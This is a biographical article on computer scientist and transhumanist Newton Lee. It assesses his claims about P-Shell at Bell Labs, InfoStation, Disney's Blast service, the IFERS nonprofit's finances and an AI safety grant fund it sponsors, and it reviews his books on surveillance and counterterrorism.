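# Newton Lee: computer scientist, author and transhumanist organizer

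## Computing studies and work in industry, 1984–2006

Newton Lee is a computer scientist, author and editor in California. He chairs the California Transhumanist Party and is president of the Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships (IFERS), a nonprofit he founded in 2004. ReligionLink, a directory of experts for journalists who write about religion, lists him in both roles. Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and restricted intelligence. On the website IAmTranshuman, Lee calls it "the next logical step in the evolution of humankind". Before his transhumanist work, he spent about twenty years as a programmer, researcher and producer, first at a defence research institute and at Bell Labs, then at a library software company, at a maker of CD-ROM storybooks and at Disney.

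Most of what is in print about those years comes from Lee himself. The fullest dated account is *Dr. Newton Lee*, a CV-style profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological catastrophe. Lee very probably supplied it. Three of its claims, about Bell Labs, a library catalogue and a forum at Disney, recur almost word for word in Vincennes University's *Newton Lee*, a staff page from his time as a visiting professor there, and in ExpertClick's *Professor Newton Lee, Institute for Education, Research & Scholarships*, a member's entry in a directory of experts. These two pages therefore don't independently confirm the claims.

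Claims about his career therefore come in three kinds. Some are independently documented, meaning that a publication, an official record or an outside account confirms them. Others rest on the word of an employer or publisher, who may have checked them or just printed what he sent. The rest are self-reported, supported only by his own notices. The same institution can supply more than one kind. A university, for example, is a good source for the degrees it has conferred, but a much weaker one for what a staff member did at a telephone company thirty years earlier.

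### Degrees and defence research

Lee's degrees are well documented. *Here are the Hokies in your neighborhood*, a 2005 article by Harris in Virginia Tech's alumni magazine, lists a computer science degree in 1982 and a master's in 1983. The Vincennes staff page adds an electrical engineering degree from Vincennes University, which the Lifeboat Foundation profile lists as an A.S., an associate degree that usually takes two years. His specialization in artificial intelligence, his summa cum laude at Virginia Tech and his perfect grade average at Vincennes are self-reported.

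Lee's doctorate is honorary. Vincennes University's list, *Honorary Doctorates*, includes him under 2000 as Doctor of Computer Science. No biographical notice of him mentions an earned doctorate, so the "Dr." that often appears before his name must refer to this award.

By his own account, Lee began his career in 1984 at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. He was an intern and then a member of the research staff, and he worked on military standards for Ada, a programming language that the Department of Defense had commissioned to replace the hundreds of incompatible languages its contractors used for weapons software. Programmers also depend on editors, compilers and debuggers, so in the mid-1980s the department was drafting a standard interface between such tools and the computers they ran on, which would allow a tool built for one machine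 to be moved to another. Lee's work was probably part of this effort, but no account from the institute describes what he contributed.

A later author notice, The Portobello Bookshop's *Newton Lee*, also describes him as the developer of an expert system for counterterrorism at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the designer of another, on pharmacology and drug interactions, at Virginia Tech. An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions in a narrow field by applying rules that programmers have taken from human specialists. A student of artificial intelligence in 1983 could well have built one. However, the Lifeboat profile, which covers his career employer by employer, mentions neither system and lists only the Ada research for his time at the institute. Both systems are self-reported, and the counterterrorism claim appeared after Lee had begun to publish books on that subject.

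### P-Shell at Bell Labs

By his own account, Lee joined AT&T Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, in 1985. *Programming with P-Shell* (Lee, 1986), a fourteen-page article in the magazine *IEEE Expert*, independently documents his work there on a system named P-Shell. It lists him as the sole author and Bell Labs as his affiliation.

P-Shell was a kit for building expert systems. *Are Maintenance Expert Systems Practical Now?* (Waldes, Lustgarten and Stolfo, 1985) explains that such systems usually have a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of thumb of a field, and an inference engine, which applies them to the case at hand. Programmers of the period called a system without its knowledge a shell, and it could be reused in a different field. The abstract of *P-Shell* (1986), in Bell Labs' online archive, describes a set of tools, modules and library routines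 in Prolog that ran under C-Prolog, one version of the language, on UNIX. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules and then poses a question, and the computer searches for an answer.

A programmer using P-Shell could represent knowledge in several forms. Suppose a telephone company wants to record that cable 7 runs through terminal box 3. In first-order predicate logic, a notation for statements about objects and the relations between them, this is a relation with two arguments, `runs_through(cable7, box3)`, and the same notation can express general truths about all cables. A semantic network stores the fact as two points joined by a labelled link. A frame stores it as an entry on a kind of form. Cable 7's frame has slots for its length, age and box, and if a slot is empty, the program can use a default value from the frame for cables in general. Production rules are if-then instructions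 for what the program should conclude or do when certain facts hold. P-Shell also had procedures, tables and trees, which are common in most programming languages.

Knowledge in any of these forms is inert until the program has some method for deciding which rule to apply next. P-Shell offered four such methods, and the two most important, backward chaining and forward chaining, are easiest to follow on a small case. Here are three invented rules about telephone repair in Prolog notation, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

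```
suspect_box  :- many_reports, repairs_in_one_box.
replace_seal :- suspect_box, damp_box.
watch_list   :- many_reports.
```

The program also has three facts about a particular cable: customers have reported many faults (`many_reports`), most of the repairs were in one terminal box (`repairs_in_one_box`), and the box is damp (`damp_box`).

Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether to replace the seal on the box. The program looks for a rule that ends in `replace_seal` and finds the second rule, which has two conditions, `suspect_box` and `damp_box`. `suspect_box` is not among the facts, but the first rule ends in it and needs `many_reports` and `repairs_in_one_box`. Both are facts, so the box is suspect. `damp_box` is also a fact, so the program answers yes. It never uses the rule about the watch list, because it doesn't need that rule to answer the question.

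Forward chaining starts from the facts rather than from a question. On the first pass, the rules for `suspect_box` and `watch_list` both have all their conditions met, so the program needs a policy for choosing between them. A common policy is to choose the rule that matches the newest facts and to settle ties in favour of the more specific rule. The three facts are equally old, so the program applies the rule with two conditions and adds `suspect_box` to its facts. This completes the conditions for `replace_seal`, and the program applies that rule next because it matches the newest fact. The program then puts the cable on the watch list and stops, because no rule can add anything further.

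Both methods arrive at the new seal. Forward chaining also produces an extra conclusion, which is wasteful if a repairman wants one answer but useful if the company wants to know everything that follows from last night's reports. Without the fact about damp, the difference is greater, because backward chaining fails to establish its single goal while forward chaining still produces a suspect box and an entry on the watch list.

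Prolog answers queries by backward chaining, so P-Shell could use that method almost unchanged. The other three methods, forward chaining, agendas and blackboards, needed extra code. An agenda is a list of pending tasks in order of priority. The program takes the top task, which may add more tasks to the list. In a blackboard architecture, several specialist modules share one workspace. A module runs when something it can use appears there, and it leaves its results for the others. Researchers had worked out all of these ideas before 1986. P-Shell was convenient because it combined them, so a programmer could try a second method without starting again in another system.

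### The claim to be first at Bell Labs

Lee appears in biographical notices as the creator of AT&T Bell Labs' "first-ever commercial artificial intelligence tool". The notices never include the tool's name, but P-Shell is the only candidate. Where the claim has a citation, it is to Lee's own article in *IEEE Expert*.

"Commercial" should mean that AT&T sold or licensed P-Shell, but for now that claim is self-reported. The Bell Labs abstract describes what P-Shell contained and how it ran, but does not mention customers, prices or a release. Abstracts of technical papers normally leave these out, so the omission is weak evidence. However, no announcement, review or customer's account of P-Shell as a product seems to have surfaced elsewhere, and software on sale usually leaves some such trace.

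The word "first" is more doubtful, because Bell Labs had an older expert system. ACE (Automated Cable Expertise) helped telephone companies decide which cables to overhaul. Vesonder and co-authors presented it in *ACE* (1983) at the main international conference on artificial intelligence, two years before Lee arrived at Bell Labs. Miller, Copp and colleagues write in *The ACE (Automated Cable Expert) Experiment* that Bell Labs built it as a trial, to demonstrate and evaluate what expert systems could do for cable maintenance. By 1985 it was past the trial stage, since Waldes and colleagues describe it as "presently marketed" by AT&T.

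Their paper also describes how ACE helped telephone companies, which kept customers' fault reports in a database called CRAS. Trained analysts searched the reports for cables that needed work, but there were too few analysts for the volume. ACE went through each day's reports using about 200 production rules. One was roughly this: if a range of lines in a cable has produced many complaints, and most of the work on them was in the terminal block, look for an address that the repairs have in common. If a cable had no history of trouble, ACE only kept a note. If the trouble was persistent, it requested more reports from CRAS and worked out whether preventive maintenance would help, what kind, and if possible where. It then emailed its findings to the right staff. Its engine used forward chaining, repeatedly matching rules against the current facts, selecting one and acting on it. It selected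 rules by the policy in the example above.

Waldes and colleagues were hardly neutral about ACE. Salvatore Stolfo had helped develop it, and the other two authors worked for a computer company in New York. But whether AT&T was marketing the system is a matter of fact that Stolfo would have known, and they published their statement a year before the P-Shell article appeared.

Lee's claim could still be true in a narrower sense. ACE was a finished application for one job, while P-Shell was a tool for making applications, so P-Shell, if Bell Labs sold it, might have been the first AI *development* tool that Bell Labs sold. However, a reader of the notices would be unlikely to take the word "tool" so narrowly.

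### InfoStation and the National Agricultural Library

According to his profile, Lee joined VTLS, a library software company in Virginia Tech's research park in Blacksburg, as a research scientist in 1989. Its customers were libraries with an online public access catalogue (OPAC), a computer catalogue that library users search. According to Library Technology Guides' *Enlarging the scope of OPACs* (1989), most libraries that had automated still had no OPAC in September of that year. Those that did had largely reproduced the card catalogue on a screen, so readers learned that a document existed and then went to find it.

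Lee (1990) presented InfoStation in a seven-page article of the same name in *The Electronic Library*, describing it as a new generation of software for the NeXT computer, a workstation with unusually good graphics and sound for its day. Users could retrieve full text, images and audio, and manipulate objects directly on the screen. In the abstract, Lee also promised expert systems and natural language processing, which would let the software handle requests in ordinary English.

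An outside account confirms that the National Agricultural Library, the US government's research library for farming and food, used the software. *National Agricultural Library*, an entry in the Council on Library and Information Resources' inventory of digital collections, describes how patrons searched the library's catalogue and called up the text, pictures and sound belonging to the records they found. Researchers could add explanations to a record, or new links from it to other images and documents. The material covered aquaculture, food and nutrition, and agricultural trade. Some came from the library's CD-ROMs and the rest from scans of its printed holdings. Where a picture needed explanation, the library linked a voice recording to it. The plan was for 10,000 pages.

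InfoStation did have the annotations and multimedia claimed in the phrase "world's first annotated multimedia OPAC". CLIR does not mention the expert systems or natural language processing, and it is unclear whether library users ever had them. CLIR attributes the software to VTLS and does not mention Lee. His sole authorship of the 1990 article is good evidence that he had a large part in InfoStation, but calling him its "inventor", as his notices do, would require knowing what his colleagues at VTLS did.

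The description of InfoStation as the "world's first" is self-reported, although the project itself is well documented. The library had already been combining media for years. *Full-Text Access and Laser Videodiscs* (Andre, 1986) describes a database there that combined digital data with pictures on videodisc, both controlled by a microcomputer. That system may have had no link to the catalogue and no way for readers to add notes, in which case InfoStation was the first at this library in the exact sense of the phrase. Confirming the worldwide claim would require a survey of library systems in 1990, and none of the notices that repeat the claim cites one.

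### Storybooks on CD-ROM

Between 1992 and 1996 Lee was lead software engineer at Media Station, which made children's storybooks and games on CD-ROM. His Lifeboat Foundation profile, the main source for this period, credits him with a scripting language and a cross-platform compiler, and with helping to develop twelve titles for Disney, Mattel, Philips, HarperCollins and SegaSoft. He also lists software engineering credits on Disney's Animated Storybook series from 1994 and on *Pocahontas* from 1996.

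The scripting language and the cross-platform compiler complement each other. An animated storybook consists of hundreds of small events, such as a bird singing when a child clicks on it. Programming each event separately in a general-purpose language is slow, and the work has to be repeated for every type of computer. With a scripting language, a designer can write an event in a line or two, and the compiler then translates the script into a form that each type of machine can run. This describes such tools in general. Lee published papers on P-Shell and InfoStation but seems to have published none on Media Station's tools, so their design and his exact share in them are known only from his own account.

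### Disney Online

Lee moved to Disney in 1996 and stayed until 2006. Harris, an independent source, confirms that he was at the Disney Internet Group in 2005. Lee's own profile lists his titles as senior producer and lead engineer.

According to an author's notice on Google Play, Lee headed the technical team of the Disney Online Games Group, which produced more than 100 online games and activities for Disney.com and the subscription service Disney's Blast. The number is plausible, since Blast alone had nearly 100 features when Microsoft launched its MSN 8 internet service, according to a release from The Walt Disney Company. A Comcast announcement from 2003 or later names some of the games, including Bee-Havior, The Haunted Mansion and Lilo's Dance Mania. Neither company lists the people who built them, so it is unknown which games Lee worked on or how closely.

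He makes a larger claim about Blast itself. According to the Lifeboat profile, he "launched the first-ever and also profitable Disney online subscription product". Disney had the idea of selling online subscriptions before he worked there. In August 1995 Jake Winebaum, the head of Disney's new online business, told The Spokesman-Review that revenue would come from subscriptions, advertising and home shopping, and that he brought expertise in subscriptions to the venture (*Disney Interactive Starts Online Service Venture*). Disney already had magazines on AOL and Prodigy, but subscribers paid those services rather than Disney.

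The product came out in the spring of 1997 as Disney's Daily Blast. Microsoft (1997) announced it as Disney's first major children's programming on the internet, with games, stories, activities, sports and news for ages 3 to 12. It cost $4.95 a month, but members of the Microsoft Network had it free for ten months. Calling it the first therefore looks right, at least among subscriptions that Disney sold under its own name. The launch is harder to credit to one person. Winebaum spoke for the service in public, and Lee does not appear in the announcements and press reports of its early years. Lee may well have run the engineering for the launch, which would be a considerable job but a different one from launching the business.

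There is little evidence for Lee's claim that Blast was profitable. A month after the launch, Winebaum predicted more than 100,000 subscribers by the end of the year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Disney’s Online Site Users Will Surpass That Of Others*. He would not disclose the current number and gave only a figure of 10,000 users during the free preview. Mother Jones' *Disney’s Daily Blast* (1998) found the site not very exciting and saw it as a way to sell sports scores and Winnie the Pooh dolls to children. By July 1998 the price was $5.95 a month or $39.95 a year, according to Internet News' *Mac Users Can Now Have a “Blast” Too* (1998), and Disney was testing a Macintosh version. Disney later merged Blast into Disney.com. Adweek reported that about 80 percent of the combined site would be free, with multiplayer games and some other features requiring a subscription. Disney was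 still offering Blast about six years after the launch, which suggests that the service was of some value to the company. But a company may also keep such a service to support its brand or to offer it to partners like Microsoft and Comcast, and without accounts, Lee's statement is the only evidence of a profit.

Even less is known about the Disney Online Technology Forum, which Lee says he founded. It is mentioned on the Vincennes University staff page and in his other notices, sometimes in the plural, and apparently nowhere else. It may have been an internal series of talks for engineers, which would fit the name and explain why outsiders never wrote about it, but the notices don't give its date, members or purpose.

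## Editing, teaching and a nonprofit institute, 2000–2026

While he was still at Disney, Lee took up editing and university teaching. In 2003 he founded *Computers in Entertainment*, a magazine published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, and he edited it until it closed in 2018. In 2004 he founded the nonprofit institute IFERS, which now handles more than a million dollars a year, most of it for projects that other people run.

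### Computers in Entertainment

*Computers in Entertainment* covered the use of computers in games, film, music and other entertainment. ACM promoted it as an online magazine in December 2003, with a press release about computer games and education. It carried research papers and interviews, which is probably why the Lifeboat Foundation profile calls it both a journal and a magazine. ACM was a nonprofit with many titles, but the profile mistakenly calls the magazine itself a nonprofit.

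The magazine's best-known contents are three interviews. Roy E. Disney, Walt Disney's nephew and a senior figure at the company where Lee then worked, appeared in the first volume in 2003. Record producer Quincy Jones followed in 2004 and *Star Wars* creator George Lucas in 2007. Citations credit the Disney and Jones interviews to the interviewees and only the Lucas interview to Lee. Lee himself says he conducted all three, which is likely for the editor of a small magazine.

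Jones also came to the magazine's awards ceremony at the American Film Institute on November 4, 2006, as did Alan Kay, a computer scientist who helped invent the graphical user interface. According to the Lifeboat profile, both men "acknowledged" IFERS there. But Lee edited the magazine and was president of the institute, so the acknowledgment was a courtesy to their host and is weak evidence about the institute's work.

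ACM announced the end of the magazine on December 28, 2018. Lee's notices include the dates of his editorship but no reason for the closure. The magazine never had another editor-in-chief, so difficulty finding a successor may have contributed to the closure, but this is a guess.

According to the same notices, his fifteen years were the longest term of any editor-in-chief in ACM's history. Where the claim is cited, the sources are the magazine's farewell notice and its home page. Both are ACM pages, so the claim has some backing from the publisher, but editors often write such texts about their own magazines. The claim also seems to be wrong. John Rice, a mathematician at Purdue University, founded ACM's *Transactions on Mathematical Software* in 1975 and edited it until 1993, a term about three years longer than Lee's.

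### University posts

Lee began teaching before the magazine. By his own account in the Lifeboat profile, he became a lecturer in 1997 at The Art Institutes, a chain of for-profit art colleges. He developed a new curriculum and taught web design, game development, animation in Flash (then the usual software for web animation) and programming in ActionScript, Flash's scripting language. ActionScript came out in 2000, so he must have taught there for some years.

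The Lifeboat profile lists him as adjunct professor of media technology at Woodbury University, near Los Angeles, from 2000 to 2018. Adjuncts usually teach part-time, so he could have held the post alongside his job at Disney. Since 2018, according to the same profile, he has taught computer game design and development at Vincennes University in Indiana. The Vincennes staff page confirms that he was a visiting professor, which makes this the best documented of his teaching posts. One directory also lists a post at San Diego State University, but the Lifeboat profile omits it while covering his other teaching in some detail, and the post needs confirmation from the university.

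Sources differ on his role at the National University of Singapore. The Lifeboat profile lists him as "Director" there from 2006 to 2014, without naming a department or programme. Other accounts list him as a member of an advisory board, citing an April 2014 version of the university's page of advisers to NUS Enterprise, its arm for start-ups and commercialization. Only Lee's own account supports the directorship. He may have held both roles, for instance if he directed a single project. But "adviser" is the safer description, since a full-time directorship in Singapore would also have been hard to combine with eighteen unbroken years of teaching in California.

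He also sat on advisory boards at Virginia Tech's computer science department, a multimedia research centre of the University of Southern California, and Murdoch University in Australia.

### What IFERS does

Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships* lists Lee as president of IFERS and 2004 as the year it became a 501(c)(3) organization, a charity that is exempt from US income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Granted AI's *Institute For Education Research & Scholarships* puts the tax ruling in 2005. Both dates can be right, because the Internal Revenue Service normally backdates the exemption of a charity that applies soon after it forms.

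The institute's stated goal is a world with "lasting peace, prosperity, and universal rights for all". It has described its work in different ways. Its profile on Idealist, a website for nonprofit jobs and volunteering, describes it as a group of volunteers who provide resources to good students, researchers and community organizations. Its recent tax returns list scientific and social research first, followed by fiscal sponsorship of "more than 150 humanitarian projects". Judging by its spending, sponsorship is by far the larger activity.

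The Fiscal Sponsor Directory gives a more exact figure of 176 projects and dates the first sponsorship to 2010. The two numbers are compatible, but it is unclear whether either counts only active projects or every project since 2010. IFERS accepts projects from anywhere and in almost any charitable field, including festivals, housing, drug treatment, disaster relief and religious work.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

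*Fiscal Sponsorship*, the International Documentary Association's page about its programme for film-makers, describes fiscal sponsorship as a contract under which a charity sponsors a project that furthers the charity's mission, so that the project can raise money.

To receive tax-deductible gifts in their own name, teachers who want to run a summer robotics camp, for example, would have to set up an organization, apply to the IRS, wait for its decision and then file a return every year. They can apply to IFERS instead. If the camp fits the institute's educational purpose, the teachers and IFERS sign an agreement that sets the fee, what the money can be spent on and who is responsible for the work.

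A donor then gives $10,000 to IFERS for the camp. IFERS issues the receipt, and the donor can deduct the whole amount, within the usual limits. The institute's fee is generally 10%, according to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory, though it varies by project. At that rate IFERS keeps $1,000 and sets aside $9,000 for the camp. When the teachers need robot kits, they send a request, and IFERS checks that the purchase serves the agreed purpose before paying. IFERS reports the gift and the spending on its own annual tax return.

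The check matters for the donor as well as the teachers because IFERS has to keep the final say over the money. If it merely passed donations on, the IRS could treat the $10,000 as a gift to the teachers, and the donor would lose the deduction.

IFERS offers three versions of the arrangement. In a direct project, the camp becomes part of IFERS and its staff become the institute's employees. In an independent contractor project, the camp still belongs to IFERS, but the institute hires a contractor to run it. In a preapproved grant relationship, the camp remains a separate body and IFERS gives it grants from money donated for that purpose. The directory also lists bookkeeping, payroll, insurance, legal services and office space among IFERS's services, so the fee can cover most of a small project's administration.

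### The institute's finances

US charities of this size file a public return, Form 990, with the IRS, and several websites republish the data. Grantable's *Institute for Education Research & Scholarships* has the totals for three years:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $903,394 | $935,807 | $1,468,485 |
| Expenses | $919,588 | $1,004,219 | $1,371,867 |
| Assets at year's end | $189,840 | $121,428 | $218,046 |

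IFERS spent $68,412 more than it received in 2023, and its assets fell by the same amount. In 2024 it had a surplus of $96,618, and its assets rose by that amount. All of the assets were cash, and it reported no debts.

The institute's revenue makes it look larger than it is. A sponsor with the final say over a gift generally records the whole gift as revenue and the later payment to the project as an expense. The robotics camp's donation would therefore add $10,000 to IFERS's revenue, although the institute keeps only $1,000. Siviq, another of these websites, lists contributions of $1,001,388 for 2024. If all of that was for sponsored projects at the usual fee, the institute's own share was about $100,000.

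The remaining $467,097 of revenue in 2024 came from "program services", the income a charity earns from its activities. Sponsorship fees could be part of this amount but can hardly be all of it, since it equals almost half of the contributions and the usual fee is a tenth. The projects probably earned some of it themselves, through course fees or ticket sales, for example.

Most of the institute's spending is on grants. Intellispect's *Institute For Education Research & Scholarships* shows $829,964 in grants for 2023, or 83% of expenses, and $1,067,135 for 2024, or 78%. The 2024 total would average about $6,000 each over 176 projects, but the amounts vary widely. The recipients listed by Intellispect include Tinker the Robot, which makes science and engineering activities for children to do at home ($190,463), and a programme that trains nurses in Haiti ($114,613). A basketball league for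 young men from poor neighbourhoods received $45,000, and a homeschooling cooperative in Baltimore a little less.

Both returns list Lee as working 20 hours a week without pay. The 2024 return also lists $241,612 in pay for officers and key employees, but its own table of officers shows no pay for any of the three. This may be a clerical error, because the 2023 return listed staff pay under ordinary wages and nothing under officers' pay. The 2024 return also lists all grants as payments to individuals, while the 2023 return listed them all as payments to organizations. The totals are more reliable than the categories, and the $241,612 entry is not evidence that Lee drew a salary.

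### The AI Safety Research Fund

The AI Safety Research Fund, one of the institute's newer projects, gives money to people who study how to keep advanced AI safe. Jaeson Booker, a software engineer and AI safety researcher, runs the fund, and IFERS is its fiscal sponsor, according to its prospectus. Lee is not among the managers and advisers listed there. IFERS provides the same administrative service to basketball players and nurses on similar terms, so the sponsorship does not show what Lee thinks about the risks of AI.

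Another fund has a similar name. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a programme of more than $10 million that began in October 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Booker's fund is separate and far smaller, and it advertises its independence from AI companies.

Booker proposed it in 2025 on Manifund, a website where people seek donations for charitable projects. He wanted $100,000 in pledges, with at least $25,000 to begin, and planned to make the first grants in September 2025. Much of the money for AI safety came from a few very rich donors and from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Booker hoped to reach other donors, including some who could give only $10 a month. He promised applicants firm deadlines and wanted to back early or unusual projects that other funders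 passed over. He rejected the usual estimates of cost-effectiveness as after-the-fact justifications for intuition. He proposed to build a portfolio as a start-up investor does, accepting that many grants would fail.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, asked why donors should give to Booker rather than directly to AI safety organizations or to an established fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He asked whether Booker had a record of good grants or had found a gap that other funders were neglecting. Booker replied that he was not claiming better judgement, but was betting that the fund could raise ten times what people were then giving, because many people worried about AI but had no easy way to act on it. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund could not reach them because it was short of capacity and its concern with the distant future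 put most people off.

This is a reasonable answer in principle. If the fund raises $100,000 and pays IFERS the usual $10,000, and half of the donors' money would have gone to AI safety anyway, the field still gains $40,000 before the fund's running costs. The field loses money if nearly all of the donations would have gone there anyway. The gain therefore depends on finding new donors, and Booker called his tenfold figure a "guestimation".

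Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, asked why new donors would need a new grantmaker, even if such donors existed. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund had the same experienced grantmakers as the Long-Term Future Fund without the exclusive focus on the distant future. Booker feared that it would run into similar limits on capacity. Kidd shared that fear but asked why a new fund with less experienced people would not face the same limits. He suggested that Booker help the existing fund hire, or build something like The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages the public to donate to other charities. If neither was possible, Booker could first build a track record by making grants through Manifund.

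Booker answered that he had already contacted the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which had encouraged him to start a separate fund and asked him to come back once it had settled its own strategy. He was open to making grants through Manifund but worried that he would try to impress the other grantmakers there. These replies show that he had looked for alternatives, but they don't answer Kidd's main objection. If Booker had a talent for finding donors, he could have used it to raise money for grantmakers who already had a track record. His better argument, made to another commenter, was that a field with so few funders suffers when one of them fails or changes its mind. One of his examples was the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had financed.

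The fund's first choice of sponsor, named in its Manifund proposal, was Anti Entropy, which had accepted the fund on condition that it raise some initial money. Booker intended to leave his sponsor eventually, and Anti Entropy's programme would have suited that plan, since *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of AI safety resources, describes it as a temporary home for projects on their way to independence. A December 2025 copy of the fund's prospectus names IFERS as the sponsor instead and marks sponsorship as completed in July. It gives no reason for the change, but the condition about initial money is one possible explanation.

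The prospectus named three candidates for immediate funding: Aether, a group studying the safety of AI agents; Samuel Gélineau, who wanted to verify the behaviour of neural networks as programmers check code for errors before running it; and Sandy Fraser, who was working on ways to control how models represent concepts internally. Seth Herd, one of the fund's advisers, also advised Aether. A fund that advertises its independence would need a rule for such overlaps, which are common in a small field.

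Granted AI's *AI Safety Research Fund*, a listing that appears to copy the fund's own website, describes a somewhat different procedure from the proposal's. Researchers send links to their work or scouts nominate them, with no formal application. The website displays the chosen projects in a queue until donors fund them. The fund promises to publish every grant and the reasons for it, though recipients may ask to remain anonymous.

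No such report seems to have appeared by late 2026. The prospectus marks the website and the opening for donations as completed, but not the first grants, scheduled for October 2025, or the public report, due that December. Booker's Manifund profile, as of November 27, 2026, does not mention any grants by the fund either, though the fund may have made some privately. The 2025 tax return of IFERS could settle part of the question, since a charity must name any organization to which it gave more than $5,000, but the return would not name individual researchers who received grants.

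## Books and book series with Springer, 2012–2024

Lee's books are easier to judge than his career in industry because anyone can read them. Springer, a large academic press, has published most of them since 2012. He wrote some alone, co-wrote others and edited the rest, so the opinions in them are not always his.

Lee wrote *Disney Stories* (2012) with Krystina Madej, a specialist in digital storytelling. It follows Disney from its early animated films to its CD-ROMs and online games, and presents the digital products as a continuation of the studio's older habit of adopting new techniques to tell stories. Lee contributed his experience of Disney's online business, which makes the book useful on that period but hardly neutral, since he had worked on some of the products it describes. The second edition (2020) has more on film technology, including computer animation, and covers the arrival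 of *Star Wars* in Disney's theme parks.

### The programme behind the subtitle

Three of Lee's books have the subtitle *Total Information Awareness*, the name of a research programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, began in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Its designers reasoned that terrorists planning an attack would leave records when they travelled, rented rooms, bought materials and called one another. The programme was to develop software that could search government and commercial databases for suspicious combinations of otherwise ordinary records, such as someone buying fertilizer and renting a van under a false name.

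Critics objected that the software would have to search everyone's records and would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that the software catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent person in a thousand. It would list 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Defenders could reply that investigators would use the list only as a starting point, but it would still be very long. Congress cut off the programme's funding in 2003, although intelligence agencies continued some of the research.

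### Facebook Nation

*Facebook Nation* came out in 2012 with a copyright date of 2013. In it, Lee (2013) mainly argues that social networks had built a civilian version of the programme that Congress had stopped, with people voluntarily sharing information about their friendships, locations and opinions, and companies having a commercial reason to store and analyse it. Lee wrote all fourteen chapters himself, on subjects from smartphones and privacy breaches to misinformation and electronic government.

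One of his examples is Carrier IQ, a program that phone companies had put on millions of handsets to diagnose network faults. Few owners knew it was there. In 2011 a programmer showed that it could register which keys an owner pressed, though its maker denied collecting what people wrote.

Lee thinks that individuals and society can benefit from sharing information, and much of the book is practical advice on doing so safely. He does not conclude that people should leave Facebook. His comparison with DARPA has an obvious weakness, because a company can misuse what it knows about its customers but cannot imprison them. In 2013, however, Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency (NSA) showed that the agency was collecting data from Facebook, Google and other companies. The leaks strengthened the comparison considerably, and Lee covered them in the second edition (2014).

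The third edition of *Facebook Nation* (2021) has 571 pages, compared with 238 in the first, and five more chapters. The additions cover Wikipedia, Facebook marketing, earning money on Instagram, and software for involving citizens in government. The emphasis also moved from privacy to the harm that social media can do. Lee recalls asking the FBI about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol while attending its Citizens Academy, a public course about the bureau. He also discusses the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager who told the Senate in 2021 that the company's products harmed children. The material on harm fits awkwardly with the chapter on becoming an Instagram influencer, although a book of practical advice can reasonably include both.

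The publicity for this edition also describes Lee as a 2021 graduate of the FBI course and includes three favourable reviews, all of earlier editions. Two date from 2013 and one from 2015, so none of the reviewers had seen the chapters on the Capitol attack or Haugen. G. K. Gupta, who reviewed the first edition for ACM's *Computing Reviews*, liked its "interesting tidbits" and mentioned its stories of people addicted to Facebook. Such stories make the book easy to read and show that addiction occurs, but they don't show how common it is.

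### Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity

In *Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity* (2013), Lee turned from companies to the government. He combined the history of American counterterrorism with journalism, personal experience and scenes from films. His main argument is that terrorism resembles a disease whose cure is education and communication, though data mining may help investigators find plotters. He adds that social media gives people who want peace a new way to reach each other.

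*Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity* quotes a prediction that the security adviser Marc Goodman made at TEDGlobal in 2012: "If you control the code, you control the world." Lee contrasts this with John F. Kennedy's remark that people can solve the problems they have made. Kennedy's remark is encouraging, but it does not contradict Goodman's, since people also make the software that attackers control.

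Brad Reid, reviewing the book for *Computing Reviews* in July 2013, called it a "relevant, useful, and genial mix" of history, current events, advice and policy. He also described its view that terrorism is a curable disease, the most doubtful part of its argument. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found in 2003 that dead Hezbollah fighters had been somewhat better educated than other Lebanese of their age, so more schooling alone is unlikely to be the cure. Lee could answer that he means education that teaches people to understand their opponents, but he would need evidence that this prevents attacks.

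The second edition of *Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity* (Lee, 2015) adds a discussion of the Snowden leaks to its account of what became of Total Information Awareness. In another chapter, Lee calls such awareness "a two-way street", apparently meaning that citizens should be able to watch the government too. The idea is attractive, but citizens have less power to watch. A government can classify its own records and demand those of its citizens, and the public learned about the NSA's collection only because Snowden broke the law.

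The second edition had seven new chapters, three of them by other specialists, on subjects including security in healthcare. Alessandro Berni praised it in *Computing Reviews* as rich, accurate and well documented, and noted its many references to the press. Press reports suit a survey of public events, but they are weaker evidence about secret programmes, where journalists often depend on officials or leaks. The reviews appeared in an ACM publication while Lee was editing ACM's entertainment magazine. That does not make them dishonest, but reviews in a journal without this connection would have been better evidence of the book's quality.

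A readers' website tags the third edition of *Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity* (Lee, 2024) with Russia, Israel, Palestine, quantum computing and non-violence, so it probably extends the book to recent wars. The tags are poor evidence of what Lee argues about these wars.

### Google It

The last of the three titles is a 564-page book that Lee edited, with about thirty other contributors. He wrote the first three chapters, about a third of the book. Their central question about data is whether Google's parent company, Alphabet, is creating a Garden of Eden or a panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a hidden guard could watch any inmate. Woodbury University's *Garden of Eden or Bentham's Panopticon?*, a notice about the book, takes its title from this question and highlights a chapter on libraries co-written by a member of its faculty.

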